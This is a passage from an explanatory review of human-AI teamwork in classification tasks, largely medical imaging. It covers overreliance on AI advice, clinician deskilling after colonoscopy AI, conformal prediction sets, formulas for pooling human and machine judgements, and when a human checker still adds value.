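Accepting more advice of both kinds can make a person more accurate, but it cannot make the pair better than the machine. Suppose a person adopts a share *a* of the machine's answers, regardless of who is right, and otherwise keeps their own. If the machine's accuracy is *m* and the person's is *h*, the final accuracy is

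*a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

which always lies between the two. With a machine at 88 per cent and a person at 85, an explanation that raises acceptance from 60 to 80 per cent lifts accuracy from 86.8 to 87.4 per cent. Even complete acceptance would only bring it to 88. To beat the machine, the person has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones, and an explanation that sounds equally convincing in both cases does not help with that.

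This agrees with the review by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations went with better results only when participants also received feedback.

### Two studies of language models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of advice from language models. Their tasks mostly involve text, such as factual questions, long documents and records of AI systems that may be deceiving someone. The studies therefore offer little evidence about how often people notice errors in images, but they include unusually detailed figures on how advice affects people's corrections.

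Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions and recruited more than 420 people to answer them. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9 per cent. The best rule for choosing between the two answers, based on the confidence of each, was right 69.3 per cent of the time. That is about 4 more questions than the model alone, and the researchers estimate that a study of this size had only a 5 per cent chance of detecting such a gain.

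People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would have given only about 78 per cent accuracy. The rules found few of these questions because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

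Xu and colleagues then gave people advice on the questions about which the model was least confident, showing them its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller increase. The researchers see this as overreliance, partly because participants tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. But participants' accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong.

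Shi and colleagues did find a loss. They collected answers from 416 people to the 3,957 items described earlier, both without help and with two kinds of help. In one, people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Question in parts (Gemini) |
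|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Share of all items on which people were right and the model wrong | 12.7% to 7.1% | 13.2% to 8.0% |

The second figures in the last row can be calculated from the others. With Gemini's help, people became 2 points more accurate overall, but the number of errors they could correct fell by about two-fifths. The harm can be serious when the task is to catch something dangerous. Without help, people correctly judged 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, compared with 81.2 per cent with help in the first version and 84.9 per cent in the second.

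The answers give some idea of why this happened. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people rarely chose the right one. On two of the eight sets of items, they picked it only 11 and 16 per cent of the time. In the version with parts, Gemini left people little to do. On one large set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

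Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so assistance may not have caused all of the change. On two sets, the models whose errors they counted could search the web, but the versions that advised people could not. Part of the 26-point fall in accuracy on one of those sets may therefore be due to bad advice rather than too much trust in good advice.

Assistance also made it harder to combine the answers afterwards. People who had worked through Gemini's parts reported more confidence, so a rule that favours the more confident judge chose their answers more often. The resulting hybrid was 0.5 points less accurate than one with unassisted people, although chance could explain a difference of that size.

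The two studies probably differ because Xu and colleagues offered help only on questions that the model found hard. Unaided people got most of those wrong too, so the help could not have prevented many corrections. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people could correct more than a third of the model's errors before they saw its advice.

### Loss of skill with regular use

People who work with a program every day may also get worse at doing the task without it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection programs mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

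Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

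After the program arrived, the adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Comparing two periods cannot establish that the program caused the fall. The later patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the groups probably differed in other ways too. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

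If the fall is real, it also complicates the evidence that these programs work. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the same doctors in a trial worked with the program on some days and without it on others, and became less attentive on the days without it, their lapses would make the program look more helpful than it was. Zhou notes that one would have to check each trial's design to know whether this happened.

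A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI program, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which they could do without laboratory results.

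| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp after the program was removed were 1.03 times their original odds (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Neither ratio adjusts for differences between patients, such as age or reason for the examination. A modest loss is still possible, but both intervals exclude the ratio of 0.69 found in Poland. The evidence is weaker for the inexperienced group because three of its members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

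Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Regular use may temporarily change how people look at the screen without destroying their ability. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection program was running. Two other studies were more encouraging. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over three years of use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that trainees who learned with a program did better in later examinations.

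Even a temporary change matters if it lasts as long as the person uses the program, because that is when they have to notice what it misses. The change also affects deferral, because a hospital that measured its doctors' accuracy before introducing a program may overestimate how well they will do on the images the program hands them.

### Remedies

One proposal is to make people judge an image before they see the machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI. But people can still see the advice and then change a right answer to a wrong one. In American breast screening, radiologists had to read each mammogram before checking the marks made by older detection programs, yet false alarms rose at the clinics that adopted the programs. The more certain benefit is that the first answer is on record,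 so a formula can combine it with the machine's and a clinic can keep measuring how often its staff would have been right alone.

Showing the machine's confidence has had mixed results. The successful experiment with noisy photographs displayed it, but so did the mammography program that Chen and colleagues tested, and readers using that program still missed more cancers. A confidence score can warn people about an error only when the score is low. If the program misses a cancer entirely, there may be no mark and so no score to question. Shi and colleagues hid the model's confidence from people who saw the three candidates, because displaying it can encourage people to defer to the leading answer, but showed it to people who worked through the question in parts. Corrections fell by a similar amount in both versions.

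A *prediction set* shows confidence in another way, by listing every plausible label instead of the single best one. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets so that they contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent.

1. Run the classifier on images with known labels that it did not see in training, and record for each image one minus the probability it gave to the true label. A high score means that the truth surprised the classifier.
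2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off that covers the chosen share of them. With 99 images and a target of 90 per cent, this is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new image, list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for wolf, 0.40 for husky and 0.05 for all other labels combined gets the set "wolf or husky". One with 0.95 for bear gets only "bear". The person can therefore see from the size of the set how uncertain the classifier is. The 90 per cent guarantee holds on average for new images from the same source, so the sets may contain the true label far less often for a difficult kind of image.

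*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the truth equally often, which shows the value of letting the size vary. This may also help explain why the three candidates in Shi and colleagues' study helped so little, since people can't tell from a list that is always the same length when to be suspicious.

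Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, went further and required people to choose a label from the classifier's prediction set. This worked better than letting them choose any label. The restriction stops people from choosing a wrong label outside the set, but it also guarantees an error whenever the true label is missing. If the sets omit the true label for 5 images in 100, the pair's error rate cannot fall below 5 per cent, however skilled the person is. Larger sets lower that limit but give the person less help. The method offers little help with yes-or-no questions, because a set containing both answers shows only that the classifier is unsure.

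Feedback has better support in image recognition, though mainly from studies of everyday photographs. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave participants the correct answer after every trial, and the participants used the machine's advice almost perfectly. The feedback needs to reflect the machine's real performance. Dratsch and colleagues also showed radiologists the system at work before the test, but on 10 cases chosen to make it look infallible. A hospital could train its staff on past images with confirmed diagnoses, including the program's mistakes in their usual proportion, without waiting years for the outcomes of current patients.

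Written descriptions of a program's weak points can replace some of that experience. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, people who saw these descriptions did better than unaided people on both birds and hotel reviews, but they beat the program only on birds. Someone also has to find out where the program fails before the descriptions can be written.

Another approach is to show people a model's evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw only its search results. For images, a program could mark regions worth examining without classifying them, but people might still neglect the regions it didn't mark. Dratsch has also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA News' *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, but his experiment did not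 test this.

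## Third question: whether a person still adds anything to a much better machine

Training, feedback and better displays can help people notice more of a machine's errors. But if the machine is far more accurate than the person, there are few errors left to correct, and even an ideal way of combining their answers may improve accuracy very little. People who favor keeping the person reply that average accuracy doesn't show how the machine does on the cases that matter. A person sometimes knows something that the image doesn't show, or can tell that an image is unlike anything the machine learned from.

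### The most that pooling can gain

The pooling formula of Steyvers and colleagues gives an upper limit on what a weaker judge can add. As before, *a*H and *a*M measure how clearly the true label stands out for the person and for the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. If the scores have the same spread, set to 1, the machine alone has an *r* of *a*M, and subtracting *a*M² from the formula for *r*² leaves a perfect square on top:

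*r*² − *a*M² = (*a*H − ρ·*a*M)² / (1 − ρ²)

A square is never negative, so ideal pooling never does worse than the machine alone. It gains nothing when ρ equals *a*H/*a*M, because the person's score is then a weakened copy of the machine's score plus random noise.

Suppose a person and a machine each choose between two labels, and the person is wrong on 20 per cent of images and the machine on 5 per cent. These error rates correspond to an *a*H of 1.19 and an *a*M of 2.33. With a correlation of 0.4, roughly what the Irvine group measured between people and networks, the gain in *r*² is (1.19 − 0.4 × 2.33)² / 0.84, or about 0.08. Adding the person therefore lowers the error rate from 5 to about 4.9 per cent, which means the person would have to read about 800 images to prevent one error.

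Even this small gain depends on weighting the person's score correctly. The table shows the pair's error for different weights, with the machine's weight fixed at 1.

| Weight of the person's score | Error of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 (machine alone) | 5.0% |
| 0.14 (best possible) | 4.9% |
| 0.30 | 5.0% |
| 0.51 (correct if the scores were uncorrelated) | 5.4% |
| 1 (equal weights) | 6.9% |

Someone who weighted each judge by ability but ignored the correlation would lose more than three times what ideal pooling could gain. A small mistake in measuring the correlation can also cancel the gain. If a clinic chose the weight of 0.14 because it believed the correlation was 0.4, but the true figure was 0.5, the pair's error would be 5.1 per cent.

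If the machine improves and the person doesn't, the gain in this example disappears once the machine's error falls to 1.8 per cent. Below that rate, the best formula gives the person's score a negative weight, because the score helps detect noise that affects both the person and the machine. A clinic is unlikely to count a doctor's opinion against the conclusion it supports, so in practice it would leave the opinion out.

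The limit is much looser if the two judge images in different ways. If their scores were uncorrelated, the person with a 20 per cent error rate would lower the machine's error rate from 5 to 3.2 per cent.

### Knowledge that is not in the image

The formula uses one average ability for the person and one correlation for all images, which hides a kind of case that the psychologist Paul Meehl described. A formula might correctly predict from a man's habits that he goes to the cinema every Friday, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction. Campagner and colleagues use the term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly identifies a machine's error. Such cases are not enough to improve accuracy, because people can also easily think the machine is wrong when it is right.

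Doctors do have information of this kind, such as the patient histories that improved the radiologists' diagnoses. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for it in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. An algorithm cannot distinguish two patients who look identical in the data available to it, so an expert who can do so better than chance must be using other information. The team applied the test to emergency-room decisions and found that physicians had such information, even though a standard screening tool was arguably more accurate.

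No two X-rays are identical, so the test has to be adapted for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that are *indistinguishable* to a whole class of algorithms. Within such a group, the predictions of every algorithm in the class have almost no relation to the truth. Formally, the covariance between prediction and truth is no larger than a small number α. If a person's answers are related to the truth within the group, they contain information that the algorithms have not used. The team proves that

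error using the person's answers + 4 × (covariance of those answers with the truth)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

where "error" means the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the truth. The left side uses a simple formula, fitted within the group, that turns the person's answer into a probability.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading programs from a public contest and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. Overall, the radiologists and the programs performed about equally well. But for 148 patients, all eight programs answered "atelectasis". Within this group, the radiologists could tell to some extent who had the condition, while the programs could not at all. The counts here are calculated from the published rates.

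| Reader | False alarms avoided (of 42) | Cases missed (of 106) | Total errors | Share with atelectasis when the reader said "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight programs | 0 | 0 | 42 | not applicable |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 | 59% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 | 47% |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every program on this group, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer. But two of the radiologists made only one fewer error than the programs, and the third made clearly more. Replacing the programs' answers with a radiologist's would therefore hardly have improved accuracy.

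The radiologists' answers were still informative. About 72 per cent of the group had atelectasis. The rate was 49 per cent among those the first radiologist cleared and 79 per cent among the others. That difference could help a doctor decide who needs another test, even when it isn't large enough to change the most likely diagnosis. It could also justify overruling the programs when a false alarm does more harm than a missed case.

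These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no information that the eight programs lacked. They used something in the image that the programs had missed, and a better program might learn to use it too. The reference label was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of these radiologists' apparent insight may have been habits of judgement they shared with the panel. Doctors who have examined the patient could add more than these figures suggest, if they correctly combine what they know with the program's answer.

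In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3 per cent of the time and a computer model 72.2 per cent. Yet at every level of the model's score, people's guesses carried information about the result. The model had worked from 33 summary features, such as the number of people and their ages, while the participants saw the whole photograph. People's guesses might have added less to a network trained on the photographs themselves.

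### Unfamiliar diseases and distorted pictures

A machine's lead usually comes from tests on images similar to those it was trained on. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports a contest meant to resemble clinical work more closely. Teams trained their programs on 25,331 images of eight skin conditions. The test also included other conditions, which the programs were supposed to assign to a ninth category, "not trained". Eighteen dermatologists classified images from the same test after some practice.

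The programs did better than the dermatologists on most of the eight familiar conditions. On the unfamiliar ones, the dermatologists were right 26 per cent of the time and the programs 6 per cent. The 25 best programs classified 47.1 per cent of the images of unfamiliar conditions as some form of cancer, which could have led to many unnecessary biopsies. The teams that designed the programs had known that unfamiliar conditions would appear and could prepare for them.

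Deferring to a person when the program has low confidence works only if the program has low confidence on unfamiliar diseases, but these programs mostly put them in a familiar category. The people were wrong on about three-quarters of the unfamiliar images, so keeping a dermatologist would have reduced these errors but not come close to eliminating them.

New surroundings can also lower accuracy even when the diseases are familiar. The best program in the contest had an average accuracy across categories of 82.0 per cent on images from an older benchmark, but 58.8 per cent on a collection from Barcelona that was closer to everyday practice and included the unfamiliar conditions. In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, the classifier was about as accurate as dermatologists on one set of photographs (54.5 per cent against 54.2), but less accurate on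 a set from remote consultations (46.5 per cent against 60.1). The dermatologists' figures came from earlier studies, so these comparisons are less exact than a direct test.

Poor photographs accounted for some of the classifier's errors. In a third set, it was right on 43.2 per cent of the images of adequate quality and 32.9 per cent of the others, while physicians did about equally well on both. A clinic could therefore check the quality of each photograph first and send the bad ones to a person, without relying on the classifier's confidence.

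Research on everyday photographs used to show the same human advantage, but the newest results do not. Networks now learn from billions of pictures on the web, many of them blurred or damaged, so the blur and noise in older tests are no longer new to them. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, reducing it to bent vertical lines, or covering it with stickers. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who sorted the pictures into 16 categories under laboratory conditions and could earn a bonus for doing well.

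On three of the distortions, the best model and the best person did about equally well, although people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. On the other three (stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares), the best model did far better than the best person. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. They picked the best of 58 models for each distortion afterwards, so the comparison overstates how well a user would do with one model chosen beforehand. People also saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds.

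One large network correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the undistorted pictures, 88.2 per cent of those with the checkerboard and 24.6 per cent of those with stickers. High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how far accuracy can fall on unusual ones. People also found the stickers very hard, so the network's drop in accuracy is not in itself a reason to add a person. After extra training on the distortions, the same network reached 67.4 per cent on stickers, so those pictures still contained much of the information it needed.

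A difference between the two kinds of test may explain their results. Li and colleagues changed how familiar objects looked but kept the same categories, while the skin contest added diseases that were not among the eight the programs had learned. A person's more lasting advantage may be recognising when none of the usual answers fits, which a test with a fixed list of labels cannot measure.

### Recent comparisons of people, machines and pairs

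Campagner and colleagues compared clinicians alone, a machine alone and clinicians with the machine's advice in seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a first answer, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. In the table, the first three columns of figures are error rates. The last two show how often clinicians kept their first answer when the machine disagreed, separately for right and wrong first answers.

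| Task | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Clinician with machine | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 23.7% | 19.8% | 22.7% | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG traces | 40.7% | 30.0% | 33.6% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding on endoscopy | 27.0% | 16.5% | 22.1% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 22.3% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 336 | 350 |
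| Ulcerative colitis | 17.4% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 21.2% | 22.2% | 11.8% | 45 | 9 |
| Growths in the bowel | 23.1% | 27.1% | 19.8% | 954 | 251 |

In the first four studies, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and alone it would have made fewer errors than the pair did. In the other three, the clinicians were at least as accurate as the machine, and the pair was more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger review.

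Campagner and colleagues call the result in the first four studies a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine can discourage people from correcting it. But clinicians in those studies lost far more accuracy by trusting themselves too much than by trusting the machine too much. They kept a wrong answer when the machine was right 1,339 times, and switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one only 169 times. Committing to an answer first may have made it harder for them to change their minds.

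In the study of bleeding risk, the clinicians could have corrected many of the machine's errors, because their first answers were right on 485 of the 852 occasions when it was wrong. But that study, like four of the other six, used a simulated machine. A simulated machine's errors may not fall on the images that a real program would get wrong, so people may look more useful than they would be in practice. The two studies with real programs, on spinal fractures and bowel growths, both showed complementarity, but the program was not better than the clinicians in either. The fracture study also used only 12 X-rays.

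Newer programs are not always much better than specialists, even on tasks where earlier tests suggested they were. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study by Anriot and colleagues, who asked 652 physicians and several programs to classify skin lesions into nine diagnostic categories. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult cases among the 1,117 lesions.

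| Judge | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Older network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than a year's experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm, with magnified images only | 72.2% |
| Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience | 74.2% |

In an earlier test, PanDerm alone had done slightly better than the clinicians it advised. On these harder cases, it was slightly less accurate than the most experienced dermatologists. Pooling the answers of a person and a program this close in accuracy should work well if their errors differ, but Anriot and colleagues compared people only with programs, not with person-program pairs. PanDerm also did worse when it received more information, so a program given the patient's details may not use them as well as a doctor would.

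The result was different for the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant. PanDerm correctly cleared 94 per cent of benign lesions, compared with 65 per cent for physicians. Its sensitivity and specificity averaged 82 per cent, which implies that it detected about 70 per cent of malignant lesions. Experienced dermatologists detected more. A clinic might therefore reasonably prefer the program for avoiding unnecessary biopsies and an expert for finding cancers, even for the same lesions.

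### Where a person is still worth having

Breast screening provides the best evidence for letting a program read some images alone, because radiologists in the Swedish trial found very few cancers among the mammograms with low scores. There is much less evidence for removing people from tasks where no one has shown that the program works well on large numbers of unselected patients.

The case for keeping a person is strongest when a few errors do far more harm than the rest. Suppose that over 10,000 images a checker prevents 5 catastrophic errors but turns 45 right answers into minor errors. That adds 40 errors, which raises the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. The checker is still worthwhile if a catastrophic error does more than nine times as much harm as a minor one, though a hospital that judged only by the error rate would dismiss the checker.

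Ordinary tests are also too small to reveal such errors. If a program makes a catastrophic error on 1 image in 10,000, a test with 1,000 images has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A hospital that reads 100,000 images a year would see about ten such errors a year. Even a perfect result on 1,000 images is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

A person can prevent these errors only by noticing them, which is harder after seeing the program's answer. Judging the image before seeing that answer takes as much work as reading it without the program, so a hospital might do this only for unusual cases, such as poor photographs, rare symptoms or images from a new scanner.

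Even a person far too inaccurate to overrule a program on any single image can help by checking a sample. Suppose a person with 20 per cent error and a program with 5 per cent error answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 23 images in 100. If a new scanner raises the program's error to 30 per cent, they will disagree on about 38. The first figure usually varies by only about 4 either way, so a daily sample of 100 images would probably reveal the problem. A sample that size can quickly catch a broad failure, but it would almost never include an error that occurs once in 10,000 images.
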